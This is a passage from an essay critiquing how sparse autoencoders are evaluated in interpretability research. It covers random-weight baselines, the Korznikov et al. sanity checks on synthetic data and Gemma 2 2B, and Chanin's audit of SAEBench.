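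None of these choices is evidence that SAEs work. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) gave an early warning in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing, and the latents were about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which appeared at a 2026 conference, reports similar results for a wide range of model sizes and many settings.

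In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) in Moscow randomized part of the SAE instead of the language model. They began with artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each example by adding together about 20 of them. Ideally, an SAE with 3,200 latents should learn every direction.

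When all directions were equally common, TopK, an SAE design that keeps a fixed number of latents active for every input, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs, which let that number vary, recovered almost none, although they reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data.

Real concepts are not equally common, so the researchers also made some directions much rarer than others. TopK now recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, and nearly all the directions they found were common. Reproducing the activations well is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. Gemma Scope 2 combines two of the three less successful designs, JumpReLU and Matryoshka.

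The artificial data may be harder than real activations in one respect, because it combines 20 directions at once in 100 dimensions, or one for every five. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B used about 160 latents at a time for 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14. The researchers argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder, since real concepts also tend to occur together.

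### The test on real activations

Nobody knows the correct set of features for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training they had restricted. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the directions could move at most about 37 degrees from where they started. In a space of over 2,000 dimensions, a random direction has practically no chance of starting that close to any given concept's direction. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, which largely determined the texts that would activate each latent.

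They scored the SAEs on how much variation the copy reproduced, how well a single latent could detect a concept, and how well someone could edit one fact in the model without disturbing others. An edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. These are the results for one design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Variation reproduced | Detection with one latent | Editing |
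|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

A fourth measure was how well a language model's description of a latent predicted which texts would activate it. The version with near-random directions scored 0.88, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90.

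Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the handicapped versions match fully trained SAEs, but they take the best handicapped version separately for each measure, and no single version comes close on all of them. Across 30 comparisons on different layers and models, with three training runs each, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reproducing variation in all 30, at detection in 21 and at editing in 20.

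Two of the measures are also less informative than they look. The description test depends on which texts activate a latent, which is determined by the encoder. The version that scored 0.88 had a fully trained encoder. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The editing score is the average of two parts, whether the target fact changed and whether the others stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would fail the first part and pass the second, for a score of about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, all the SAEs, trained or not, scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so the score barely differed between them.

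The detection result is the most damaging. An SAE with tens of thousands of latents gives a researcher many chances to find one that happens to match a concept, even if its direction is random. It is therefore risky to cite a well-matched latent as proof that the model represents the concept that way.

The revised paper describes itself as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". An earlier version drew a stronger conclusion.

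### Responses from people who build SAEs

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked whether the scores from SAEBench's tests changed when he repeated them on the same SAE, whether they agreed with the ground truth on artificial data, and whether they could distinguish a well-trained SAE from one at an earlier stage of training. Two of the tests failed more than one of these checks, and he advises researchers to stop using them to evaluate SAEs. The others were noisier than many people had assumed.

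Chanin had also helped build a larger artificial benchmark, SynthSAEBench, with 16,000 known features. Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on it and again found that TopK recovered the features best.

These results do not fit escalation well. Someone who wanted to protect years of work on SAEs would have little reason to publish evidence that the field's favourite tests are unreliable. Such evidence could still protect that work by making bad scores easier to dismiss, but this explanation is less likely because Chanin's audit casts doubt on good scores as well as bad ones.

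The artificial data raise a problem for the argument that SAEs are best at discovery. Korznikov and colleagues did not test discovery, and a latent with a poor direction can still suggest a good hypothesis, as Peng and colleagues argue. But the SAEs found common patterns in the artificial data and missed rare ones. This matters less to a social scientist who wants to know what makes headlines popular than to a safety researcher looking for a rare and dangerous concept.

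Korznikov and colleagues ask anyone proposing a new SAE design to also train the three handicapped versions and report the gap on each measure. At 12 hours per SAE, this would add about 36 hours on one graphics card, which people who use SAEs because trials take little compute should be willing to spend. If new SAE papers keep leaving out the comparison, the low compute needed for trials will be a less convincing explanation for why people continue to use SAEs.
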